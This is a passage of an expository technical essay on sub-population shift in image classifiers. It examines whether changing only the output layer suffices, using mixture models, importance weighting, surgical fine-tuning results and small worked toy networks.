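# Sub-population shift within label classes, and how much of a trained model must change to meet it

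## Classifiers, sub-classes and the claim to be examined

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on many thousands of correctly labelled pictures. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network does well on new pictures as long as they resemble the training pictures, but they often stop resembling them because the cameras or the things being photographed change. Researchers call this difference between the training data (the source) and the data the model now has to handle (the target) a distribution shift.

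The kinds of object within a label can change while the set of labels stays the same. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024), a benchmark for models whose data changes over time, includes shifts of this kind in CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs that each have a coarse label and a fine one. The coarse label "vehicle" at first covers only bicycles and motorcycles. Pick-up trucks join them, then buses replace one of the original kinds and trains replace the other, leaving pick-up trucks, buses and trains. The other labels change in a similar way. "Mammal", for example, starts as mice and shrews and ends as hamsters, rabbits and squirrels. The model has to predict only the coarse label throughout.

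A label class is a category the model must predict, such as "vehicle". A sub-class is a narrower category within a label class, such as "bus", that the model never has to name. A sub-population shift is a change in which sub-classes make up each label class, or in their proportions. Usage varies, however. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), for example, the source and target data contain the same sub-populations and only the proportions differ. This would exclude a shift in which buses appear in a vehicle class that had contained bicycles but no buses.

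How much of a model must change to meet such a shift determines how many new labelled examples its operator must collect and how much retraining they must pay for. Ji and colleagues are thinking of medicine, where new diseases and treatments appear and recent data may be too scarce to train a good model from scratch.

### From pixels to scores

A CIFAR picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with red, green and blue values at each pixel, so the network receives it as 3,072 numbers. The network processes these in a series of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. Ji and colleagues use only convolutional networks, the design that dominated image recognition from about 2012 to 2020.

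In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) work through the arithmetic of one convolutional layer. The layer uses filters, and a filter that covers, say, 5 by 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights. The layer places the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the 75 products and a constant, and records the result. It then slides the filter along and repeats this, at 28 by 28 positions in all. A high number means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters, and each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Between layers, the network typically sets negative numbers to zero. Without some such step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single linear layer.

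Filters in the first layer often become small templates for edges at particular angles or for colour contrasts. Deeper filters are harder to interpret, but they tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters. Early layers thus tend to deal with the look of a picture and late layers with the things in it, though nothing in the network's design enforces this division. Much of the reasoning about which layers to retrain relies on this idea.

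After the last convolutional layer the network averages each map down to a single number. The resulting list is the picture's features, 512 numbers in the largest network that Ji and colleagues train. The output layer turns the features into one score for each label class:

$$s = Wh + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of features, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per label class, and $b$ holds one constant per label class. To get the score for "vehicle", the layer multiplies each feature by the matching entry in the "vehicle" row, then sums these products and the "vehicle" constant. The model predicts the label class with the highest score.

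The label "vehicle" has only one row, however many sub-classes it covers. The same 512 weights must produce a high score for bicycles, motorcycles and buses, so the layers below have to compute features whose weighted sum is high for all three.

### Training, freezing and fine-tuning

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels. The training procedure works out which direction to move each weight in every layer to reduce the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this with more pictures. The network learns whatever features help to separate the label classes in the source data, rather than using features someone designed. Training a network on bicycles and motorcycles labelled "vehicle" does not directly encourage features suited to buses, although the network may happen to learn some.

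When the data shifts, the engineer typically has the source-trained network and a small set of labelled target images. Those images may be too few to train a good network from scratch, so it makes sense to fine-tune the existing network, which means continuing to train it on the new data. The engineer can also freeze some layers, holding their weights at the source values while the rest train.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, put the options into one notation. Write the network as $f = f_n \circ \dots \circ f_1$, where layer $i$ has weights $\theta_i$, and choose a set $S$ of layers to train. Fine-tuning then solves

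$$\min_{\theta_i,\; i \in S} \hat{L}_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$$

where $\hat{L}_{\text{tgt}}$ is the loss on the labelled target images and every layer outside $S$ keeps its source weights. If $S$ contains all the layers, this is full fine-tuning. If it contains only layer $n$, it is output-layer retraining, which many papers call linear probing. Lee and colleagues' own term, surgical fine-tuning, covers training any one contiguous group of layers while the others stay frozen. Their interest is mainly in groups that earlier practice had left alone, such as the first few layers.

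These options differ greatly in how many weights they change. The largest network in *Seq-to-Final* has about 11 million weights. With 20 label classes and 512 features, its output layer has 20 × 512 + 20 = 10,260, or about 0.1% of the total. Retraining only the output layer also leaves the features unchanged, so a photograph of a bus produces the same $h$ before and after, and only the weighted sums change. If the features do not distinguish buses from large pieces of furniture, for example, no choice of $W$ will separate them.

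Full fine-tuning has no such limit, but with few target images it can fit accidental features of those images and overwrite useful things the network learned from the source. Lee and colleagues state that the case for freezing depends on scarce target data, and that training more layers will help where such data is plentiful. So any claim that some layer "must" change depends on how much target data is available.

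Course slides from Georgia Tech describe the standard way to reuse a trained network, which is to start from the trained weights, replace the last layer with a new one that has an output for each new category, and then either update all the layers or freeze the feature layers. Under a sub-population shift, however, the categories stay the same, so the old output layer still has the right shape and its "vehicle" row is a sensible starting point.

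### Three families of shift

Lee and colleagues sort distribution shifts by where the change falls on the way from picture to label.

In an input-level shift, the appearance of the pictures changes but their content stays the same. Lee and colleagues use image corruption as an example. Their source is CIFAR-10, a related collection with ten label classes, and their target consists of the same kinds of photographs with blur, noise or snow added. Ji and colleagues build milder versions, such as a red tint that adds 30 to the red value of every pixel. The tint is a global shift, meaning that the same transformation is applied to every image whatever its label. The natural repair is near the input, because if the early layers can compensate for the tint, the features come out as before and the later layers can stay unchanged.

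An output-level shift changes the labels but not the images. For example, if the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are numbered from 0 to 9 and each label $y$ is replaced with $9 - y$, planes get the label for trucks and trucks get the label for planes. The features still separate planes from trucks as well as before. Reversing the order of the rows of $W$ and the entries of $b$ repairs the model completely, and every layer below the output can stay frozen.

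The change from bicycles to buses is a feature-level shift. The model will meet different shapes and parts under the same label, but the photographs are as sharp as before and the label's meaning is unchanged, since a bus was always a vehicle. Lee and colleagues illustrate this family of shifts with the class "vegetables", which contains different vegetables in the source and in the target. Ji and colleagues call the family intermediate-level and add conditional rotation to it, in which images from some label classes turn 30 degrees clockwise and images from the rest turn 30 degrees counterclockwise. Sub-population shift and conditional rotation are both class-conditional, meaning that the change differs from one label class to another.

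Lee and colleagues base the sorting on an argument for why a partial repair should be enough. In each family, they reason, one aspect of the data changes and the others stay the same, so most of what the network learned remains valid. They connect this to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, from the theory of causation, which holds that the process that generates the data consists of separate modules and that a change to one leaves the others intact. A classifier works in the opposite direction, from picture to label, so a change in one module should call for a change in the corresponding part of the network. This is a reasonable heuristic, but ordinary training does not force a network's layers to correspond to the stages of a causal process.

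### What Ji, Alaa and Sontag claim

Ji and colleagues use the same three families and give a remedy for each. Citing Lee and colleagues, they write that input-level shifts can usually be handled by changing the layers closer to the input, and output-level shifts by changing only the last layer. They treat conditional rotations and sub-population shifts together and write, "Addressing these shifts requires larger changes in the model." They cite no source for this sentence, and the only support beside it is the preceding remark that both transformations depend on the label class.

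In an appendix on measuring shift, Ji and colleagues call label flips relatively easy, because only the output layer needs retraining, and describe intermediate-level shifts as more difficult. This implies that retraining the output layer is not enough when buses replace bicycles, but they do not say so outright, nor do they say which layers would have to change instead.

The claim to be examined has two parts. The location claim is that layers below the output layer must change. The size claim is that this change is larger than the one a global shift requires.

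The location claim is fairly easy to test by retraining a source-trained model on a fixed set of labelled target images in two ways, once changing only the output layer and once changing lower layers too. If retraining only the output layer gives clearly worse results, the features were part of the problem.

The claim about size is harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues do not define "larger". It could mean the number of layers that have to train, how far the weights move, or the number of target images needed to reach a given accuracy. These measures can give different answers. A model might adapt by changing every layer slightly or by rewriting one layer and leaving the rest untouched, and it is not obvious which is the larger change. The comparison also depends on the strength of each shift. A complete turnover of sub-classes would probably require more change than a faint red tint,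 and a severe blur more than the arrival of one new kind of vehicle.

Either claim could be true without the other. If retraining one block of layers in the middle of the network were enough for it to classify buses as "vehicle", the location claim would hold, but those layers might need to change no more than early layers do for a tint. Lee and colleagues' causal argument suggests this outcome, since it treats a feature-level shift as one more local change, at a different depth from the others. The size claim is therefore Ji and colleagues' own addition, and support for surgical fine-tuning does not automatically extend to it. The size claim could hold without the location claim if the old features worked well for buses but the output layer's weights had to change a lot to use them.

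## What a swap of sub-classes does to the data distribution

Both claims are about how a network should respond to a change in the data, so that change needs an exact description first. Let $X$ stand for an image, $Y$ for its label class and $s$ for its sub-class. The pictures that a model meets under the label "vehicle" follow some probability distribution, $P(X \mid Y = \text{vehicle})$. Every vehicle is a vehicle of some kind, so this distribution is a mixture, meaning a weighted sum of the distributions of the sub-classes:

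$$P(X \mid Y) = \sum_s P(s \mid Y)\, P(X \mid s, Y)$$

The weight $P(s \mid Y)$ is the share of the label class that belongs to sub-class $s$. The component $P(X \mid s, Y)$ is the distribution of pictures in that sub-class. If half of the source vehicles are bicycles and half are motorcycles, each has weight 0.5, and buses and trains have weight zero.

In a sub-population shift the weights change and the components do not. Photographs of motorcycles look the way they did before, but the model meets more or fewer of them. The shift takes three forms:

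- Under reweighting, no weight rises from zero. Motorcycles might go from 50% of vehicles to 80%, but the target has no kind of vehicle that the source lacked.
- Under introduction, a sub-class that had a weight of zero gets a positive one. The weights must still add up to one, so the others shrink. When pick-up trucks join bicycles and motorcycles, each of the old kinds might go from a half to a third.
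- Under replacement, one weight rises from zero and another falls to zero.

Ji and colleagues use the term only for introduction and replacement, the two kinds of step in their CIFAR-100 sequence.

### A worked example

A classifier's accuracy on a label class is also a weighted sum, with the same weights. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of bicycles and 90% of motorcycles right. With equal shares, its accuracy on vehicles is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.925. If the shares move to 20% bicycles and 80% motorcycles, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.91. Even if every vehicle were a motorcycle, it would be 0.90. So an operator who has measured accuracy on each source sub-class knows in advance that no reweighting can push accuracy on the class below the lowest of those figures.

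*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* proves the general rule. For a fixed model, the average loss changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new weights, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest sub-population losses. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. In the example, both weights move by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. The gap in error rates is 0.05, so the bound is 0.015, which equals the fall in accuracy from 0.925 to 0.91. The bound is always exact for two sub-populations, but the actual change can be smaller when there are more.

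Reweighting the groups can't push overall accuracy below the accuracy on the worst group, but that can still be low. The same paper includes a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. When the majority groups supplied 90% of the training data, the model's accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was only about 31% on the worst one. A shift towards that group would lower overall accuracy a lot, even though the training data contained examples of it.

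If buses and trains replace the bicycles and motorcycles in equal shares, and the classifier gets 40% of buses and 60% of trains right, its accuracy on vehicles is 0.50. The source accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 did not rule this out. The bound still holds formally if all four kinds count as sub-populations and the absent ones have a weight of zero. The distance is then 1 and the gap is 0.55, so accuracy could fall by up to 0.55, and it actually falls by 0.425. But calculating the gap requires the accuracy on buses, which nobody can measure without pictures of buses.

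An introduction falls between these cases. If pick-up trucks join and each kind makes up a third of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles contribute (0.95 + 0.90)/3, or about 0.62, to accuracy on vehicles, however badly the model does on trucks. If the model gets 70% of trucks right, accuracy on vehicles is 0.85. The contribution from the existing sub-classes shrinks as the new sub-class's share grows.

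### Why importance weighting needs examples of every sub-class

The standard remedy for a change in proportions is importance weighting. Each source example counts in the training loss according to how much more common such examples are in the target:

$$w(x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x, y)}{p_{\text{src}}(x, y)}$$

Suppose the vehicle class shifts from 50% bicycles and 50% motorcycles to 20% and 80%, while the label classes stay equally common. Each bicycle picture then gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each motorcycle picture gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Applying these weights to the source accuracies gives the correct target accuracy, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.90 = 0.91, from source pictures alone. The same weighting works for the loss, so training on the weighted source data amounts to training for the target.

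For a picture of a bus, the numerator is positive and the denominator is zero, so the weight is undefined. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives the general condition that the target must be absolutely continuous with respect to the source, meaning that anything with zero probability in the source also has zero probability in the target. When buses and trains replace every other kind of vehicle, the bicycle and motorcycle pictures get a weight of zero, and the weighted training data contains no vehicles.

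Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, sort distribution shifts by support, the set of image-label pairs that have positive probability. They prove that the weighted source loss equals the target loss for every classifier if the source support covers the target support. A shift that only changes the proportions of the sub-classes meets this condition, even if a sub-class disappears from the target. If the target support includes pairs outside the source support, the weighted loss is always too low because it leaves out the loss on those pairs. Their example is a class with several sub-classes, some of which are missing from the training data.

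A loss that is too low can still produce a good classifier. Fang and colleagues demonstrate this with points in a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data covers only the two squares on the left, red above and blue below, while the test data covers all four. A classifier that extends its horizontal boundary to the right gets every point correct if the right-hand squares have the same colours as their neighbours, but only 50% if the colours are reversed. The 200 training points look alike in both cases, so no weighting of them could reveal which case applies. Similarly, a source-trained classifier may happen to classify buses as vehicles, but no weighting of bicycles and motorcycles can ensure that it does.

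A sub-class that is present but rare causes a milder form of the problem. If buses make up one in a thousand source vehicles and half of target vehicles, each bus picture gets a weight of 500. In a source with a thousand vehicle pictures, a single photograph would then carry about half the loss for the class. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with such instability by mixing some of the target density into the denominator:

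$$w_\alpha(x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x, y)}{\alpha\, p_{\text{tgt}}(x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{src}}(x, y)}$$

For $\alpha$ above zero, this weight is at most $1/\alpha$. It is finite even for a sub-class that the source lacks, but the source has no pictures of that sub-class to apply it to. Fang and colleagues likewise note that this weight is well defined when the target has new support, but that training with it uses no data from outside the source.

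Their own method splits a small set of labelled target images into those that resemble the source data and those that do not. It then reweights the source data to match the first group and adds the second group to the training data. They tested it on CIFAR-100, where the source data covered two of the five sub-classes in each label class, such as bicycles and buses for one of the vehicle classes, and the test data covered all five. The method generally did better than importance weighting alone, but the improvement depends on having labelled images of the missing sub-classes.

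An experiment in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) avoids the zero denominator in a similar way. The source class "fruit" contains strawberries and pineapples, among others, and the target class contains acorns and corn. Before splitting the data for training and testing, the experiment adds a small number of labelled target examples to the source, which turns the replacement into an extreme reweighting.

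### Rotations, label flips and other hard cases

Ji and colleagues classify rotations, tints and noise as covariate shifts, because $P(X)$ changes, and sub-population shifts and conditional rotations as conditional shifts, because $P(X \mid Y)$ changes. But turning every picture by 30 degrees also changes $P(X \mid Y = \text{vehicle})$, since the class now consists of tilted vehicles. A change in $P(X \mid Y)$ is therefore not enough to tell a swap of sub-classes from a global rotation.

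A global rotation differs from a swap of sub-classes in that it applies the same map to every label class. Turning the source images by 30 degrees gives the target images, for vehicles and mammals alike. No comparable operation turns bicycles into buses and also mice into hamsters. Strictly speaking, a single function on images could send each bicycle picture to some bus picture and each mouse picture to some hamster picture, so the definition has to allow only operations that someone could specify without knowing what a picture shows, such as a red tint. Random noise qualifies if the same random procedure applies to every picture.

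Conditional rotation also fails this test, because the direction of rotation depends on the label. But it adds no new sub-classes: a model tested on tilted bicycles has already seen bicycles in training. The mixture weights stay fixed while the components change, which is the reverse of a sub-population shift. So although Ji and colleagues group the two shifts together, evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

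This distinction only works if the list of sub-classes is fixed beforehand. If "tilted bicycle" could count as its own sub-class, a conditional rotation would be a replacement. The distinction also depends on how finely the list divides each label. If "dog" is a sub-class of the label "mammal", swapping poodles for Labradors leaves every weight unchanged and alters one component. If the list goes down to breeds, the same swap is a replacement. In CIFAR-100, the fine labels serve as the list by convention.

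The definition must also require that each sub-class keeps the same label in source and target. Without this condition, a label flip, such as giving planes the label for trucks, would count as a replacement under the mixture formula.

### Why an ideal classifier need not change

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) builds this condition into its model. It divides the source and target images into matching parts and assumes that each part has one true label across both, even where its source and target images do not overlap. One illustration pairs poodles eating dog food in the source with Labradors eating meat in the target, all under the label "dog".

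If every image has one correct label, $P(Y \mid X)$ does not depend on which sub-classes are common. A clear photograph of a bus shows a vehicle with probability one, whether buses are half of all vehicles or a thousandth. Statisticians define covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ that leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ the same, so a swap of sub-classes is both a covariate shift and a conditional shift. The two terms come from two ways of factoring the same joint distribution, $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, and one change can appear in both. Strictly, $P(Y \mid X)$ is undefined in the source for images that cannot occur there, so if the source has no buses, its value for bus images comes from the assumption that every image has one correct label.

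A classifier that labels every picture correctly would therefore need no change when buses replace bicycles. Label flips would force even this classifier to change, because they make the old answers wrong. Under a swap of sub-classes, the need for change comes from what the network failed to learn from the source, so the amount of change depends on the network as well as on the shift. Two networks that do equally well on bicycles and motorcycles may need very different changes if one happens to have features that suit buses.

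*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) reports that, as the amount of data grows without limit, importance weighting helps only if the model is mis-specified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the correct answer everywhere. For example, a straight boundary between classes that are not linearly separable must misclassify some examples, and the boundary with the fewest errors depends on the proportions of the sub-classes. A model that can classify every example correctly does not have to trade some errors for others.

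The argument about the ideal classifier holds for all clear pictures, but ambiguous ones are an exception. Suppose that vehicles and furniture are equally common, that half of the target vehicles are buses, and that half of the furniture is wardrobes in both source and target. A blurred grey oblong appears in two of every million bus photographs, in one of every million wardrobe photographs, and nowhere else. In the source, which has no buses, the oblong is certainly furniture. In the target it is a vehicle with probability 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. The best answer has changed, although the components and the meanings of the labels have not. Some pictures will be this ambiguous at 32 by 32 pixels.

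Other papers use groups that cut across the label classes, unlike a sub-class such as buses, which are always vehicles. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) lets each sub-population have its own relation between image and label. In its example, one group consists of birds in front of their natural backgrounds and the other of birds in front of the wrong ones. A water background indicates a waterbird in the first group and a land bird in the second, so a model that relies on the background loses accuracy when the proportions of the groups change. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) has a similar case, with cows that usually stand on grass and camels that usually stand in desert. The distinction matters later because many experiments on retraining the output layer concern misleading backgrounds.

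### What happens when a subgroup is absent from training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, place several of these problems in one framework. They treat an image as a combination of core features, $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the label, and attributes, $a$, such as the background, which do not. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

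Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. They then define four basic types of shift:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test, as water does with waterbirds.
- Attribute imbalance: some attributes are much rarer than others in training but not in the test.
- Class imbalance: some label classes are rare in training but not in the test.
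- Attribute generalization: some attributes are missing from training and present in the test.

If sub-classes are treated as attributes, attribute imbalance is the reweighting of sub-classes, and attribute generalization covers both the introduction of new sub-classes and the replacement of old ones. Class imbalance changes how common each label class is and can leave the mix of sub-classes within each class unchanged.

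The study compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method, it tried 16 random settings, chose the best, and repeated it three times, training more than 10,000 models in total. Its main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst. Where the subgroups have no names, it used accuracy on the worst label class instead.

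Compared with ordinary training, training the output layer on rebalanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 points under class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance, rebalancing the data for the output layer did not improve accuracy, and rebalancing the data for the features raised it by 1.1 points. Under attribute generalization, both kinds of rebalancing lowered it by 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the field had made no progress on subgroups that are absent from training.

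Living17, one of the datasets in that last category, replaces every sub-class. Its 17 label classes are kinds of living thing, such as apes and bears, and models train on some sub-classes of each and are tested on others. Ordinary training scored 27.7% on the worst label class, and the other methods scored between 24.3% and 33.1%. So a few of them helped a little, even though the average for absent subgroups shows no gain. Three methods that give rare label classes more weight scored the same as ordinary training, probably because Living17's label classes are all the same size.

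Living17 is an awkward fit for the framework. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define an "attribute" for it, because its subgroups are kinds of animal. The assumption of stable core features is also doubtful if the members of a label class share few visible traits. They trained their Living17 models from scratch but started from a pretrained network for the other image datasets, presumably because Living17's pictures come from ImageNet, the large photograph collection usually used for pretraining. A pretrained network would therefore already have been trained on the "new" animals. Because of this difference in training, the 27.7% is not comparable with scores on the other datasets. More importantly for the claims about retraining, the Living17 results measure how well training on the source prepares a model for unseen sub-classes, not how much of the model has to change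 once labelled examples of those sub-classes are available.

### How recent papers use the term

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, which produced Living17, use "subpopulation shift" for shifts in which the target sub-classes are entirely absent from the source. They describe this as a less studied form, and note in a footnote that their approach could also produce milder shifts in which only the frequencies change. Cai and colleagues use the term for both kinds of shift. They give an example in which vehicles go from half cars and half motorcycles to 10% cars and 90% motorcycles, but they also write that models will meet unseen sub-populations, and that in practice the source rarely covers the target's support.

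Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly define the shift as reweighting alone. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in subgroup proportions between training and test. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues define it as a shift in the frequencies of sub-populations, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* refers to subgroups that are over- or under-represented in the source. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) formally assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same and only the groups' shares may differ. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training models that do well on every group, uses much the same definition. None of these definitions strictly forbids a share of zero in the source, but the methods built on them generally rely on some examples of each group.

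Results from this work can be misleading about a case like buses replacing bicycles. Pan and colleagues, for example, calculate how the proportions of four subgroups in the training data affect accuracy on a balanced test, using a simplified model in which the features follow normal distributions. Of the 117,649 training mixes they consider, the balanced one reaches an accuracy of 0.921 and a tenth reach at least 0.918, so many unequal mixes are almost as good as equal shares. But they assume features that separate the classes, and a source-trained network may have none that work for buses.

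The adaptation method in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* also keeps the features fixed. It changes only 8,320 of TabPFN's parameters (about 0.016%), which control how strongly the model attends to each labelled example when it makes a prediction. This substantially improves accuracy on the worst group. So a very small change to a model can be enough for the kind of shift that most recent papers address. Ji and colleagues' claim about size, by contrast, concerns shifts in which sub-classes are introduced or replaced.

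## Why one early adjustment can undo a global shift but not a swap of sub-classes

Ji and colleagues' remarks on the three families of shift, together with Lee and colleagues' theory, suggest the following argument for changing more than the output layer:

1. A global shift applies one invertible map to every image, so anyone who knew the map could recover the original pictures.
2. The first layer can absorb the inverse of that map, and every later layer then receives the same numbers as before.
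3. No such map turns the old sub-classes into the new ones.
4. Recognising the new sub-classes takes features that the source-trained model lacks.
5. The output layer can only reweigh existing features. It cannot create new ones.
6. So some layer below the output must change.

The conclusion follows from the two premises about features. The premises about maps explain why a global shift might be easier to repair, but the claim about how much the lower layers have to change needs a further premise, for example that building a feature takes more change than absorbing a map.

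### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a picture is just three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and that a source-trained network computes two features and a score:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \quad s = h_1 - h_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A positive score means "vehicle" and a negative one means "mammal". The source contains a bicycle at (2, 0, 0), which scores 2, and a mouse at (0, 2, 0), which scores −2, so the network classifies both correctly.

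A crude version of the red tint adds 3 to $x_1$ in every picture. The bicycle moves to (5, 0, 0) and scores 5, which is still right. The mouse moves to (3, 2, 0) and scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the network misclassifies it as a vehicle. Changing the first feature to $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 3)$ restores both scores exactly and alters only one number, the constant in that feature.

A swap of sub-classes brings in a train at (0, 0, 2) and a hamster at (0, 0, −2). The network ignores $x_3$, so both pictures have the features (0, 0). Any output layer gives them the same score, whatever its weights, and must get one of them wrong. The features have to start using $x_3$:

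$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3)$$

| Picture | Input | Old features | Old score | New features | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Mouse | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) | −2 | (0, 2) | −2 |
| Train | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Hamster | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | −2 |
| Truck | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | 3 |

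The repair does not change the predictions for the old cases. The truck did not need the repair. It is similar enough to bicycles on $x_1$ that the original network already classified it as a vehicle, even though the source data had no trucks. So a new sub-class does not always require a change to the network.

The repair for trains and hamsters changes two weights, each by 1. It changes more weights than the repair for the tint but moves them a shorter straight-line distance, about 1.4 instead of 3. A change below the output layer can therefore be small, and which of these two repairs is larger depends on whether we count the weights changed or measure the distance they move. If the tint had added 1 instead of 3, the mouse would have scored −1 and the network would have needed no repair.

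The tint can also be corrected at the final score. Subtracting 3 from that score, with the features unchanged, gives 2 for the tinted bicycle and −2 for the tinted mouse, the same as before the shift.

### How the first layer absorbs a map

The tint repair is a case of a general rule. Suppose the first layer computes $\text{ReLU}(Bx + c)$, where $B$ is a table of weights and $c$ a list of constants, and suppose the shift turns each picture $x$ into $Ax + a$ for an invertible matrix $A$. Replace $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ and $c$ with $c - BA^{-1}a$. On a shifted picture, the layer then computes

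$$BA^{-1}(Ax + a) + c - BA^{-1}a = Bx + c$$

inside the ReLU, which is what it used to compute on the original. All the later layers can stay frozen.

For the red tint in Ji and colleagues' benchmark, $A$ changes nothing and $a$ adds 30 to each red value, so only the constants have to change. If the red weights of a convolutional filter add up to 0.4, for example, the tint raises the filter's result by 30 × 0.4 = 12 at every position, and subtracting 12 from the filter's constant cancels this. The repair is slightly off at the border if the network pads pictures with zeros, because the padding has no tint. If the software caps pixel values at a maximum, the repair also cannot restore the differences that capping removes.

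Lee and colleagues state this reasoning as a proposition about two-layer networks of the form $f(x) = v^\top \text{ReLU}(Bx)$, where $v$ is the output layer. The network predicts a number and is trained with squared-error loss. They assume that training has brought the loss on the source to zero.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a target in which every input is $Ax$ for some invertible $A$ and keeps its old label. Changing only the first layer, to $BA^{-1}$, always brings the target loss to zero, but changing only $v$ may not be enough. To show that changing $v$ can fail, they take $A = -I$, which flips the sign of every input, and a source in which all the entries of $Bx$ are positive. After the flip all those entries are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the network outputs zero for every picture whatever $v$ is.

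The same thing happens in the toy network. Flipping the signs moves the bicycle to (−2, 0, 0) and the mouse to (0, −2, 0), so both now have the features (0, 0). No output layer can separate them, even with a constant added to the score. Changing the features to $\text{ReLU}(-x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_2)$ repairs the network.

But a sign flip is a global shift. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, it turns each image into its photographic negative. Lee and colleagues' counterexample therefore shows that output-layer retraining can fail under a shift that changes every image in the same way. If it also fails when buses replace bicycles, that supports the location claim, but it does not show that a swap is harder to repair than a global shift. In the toy network, the sign flip takes more change to repair than the swap. Both repairs alter two weights, but each weight moves by 2 for the flip and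 by 1 for the swap.

Proposition 2 covers the opposite case, in which the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by a number $t$. Multiplying $v$ by $t$ always brings the target loss to zero, but changing only the first layer may fail. The proof uses $t = -1$ and a source in which the labels and the entries of $v$ are all positive. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a positive $v$ cannot produce the new labels, which are negative. If $t$ is positive, however, multiplying $B$ by $t$ also works, because scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same factor.

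Neither proposition applies directly to a swap of sub-classes. Proposition 1 requires one linear map from the source inputs to the target inputs, and Proposition 2 requires the inputs to stay the same.

### Global shifts that a first layer cannot undo

Some global shifts have no inverse. Lee and colleagues note that brightness changes and Gaussian blur fit their simplified model but pixelation does not, because it replaces a block of pixels with a single value, so many different pictures give the same result. Random noise also has no inverse, because a layer cannot recover the number added to each pixel. Ji and colleagues add a random whole number from −3 to +2 to each value. If the six numbers are equally likely, their average is −0.5, and a first layer could subtract only that average.

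Rotation is a more serious difficulty. A 30-degree rotation cuts off the corners of the image and leaves black triangles in their place, so part of the original is lost. A 90-degree rotation loses nothing, but the first layer of a convolutional network still cannot undo it. This rotation only rearranges the pixels, so it can be written as an invertible matrix, and Proposition 1 applies to a first layer with unrestricted weights. A convolutional layer, however, must apply the same small filter at every position, so it cannot move a pixel from one side of the image to the other.

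Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, work out what a convolutional layer does with a rotated picture. Write $L_r$ for a rotation, $f$ for the picture, $\psi$ for a filter and $\star$ for the operation of sliding the filter across the picture. Then

$$[L_r f] \star \psi = L_r\,[f \star (L_{r^{-1}} \psi)]$$

So filtering a rotated picture gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the other way and then rotating the map. If an engineer turns all the first-layer filters along with the picture, the layer produces its original maps, but rotated. The second layer then receives rotated maps, so the engineer has to turn its filters too. This continues up to the last convolutional layer, after which the network averages each map down to one number and the orientation no longer matters.

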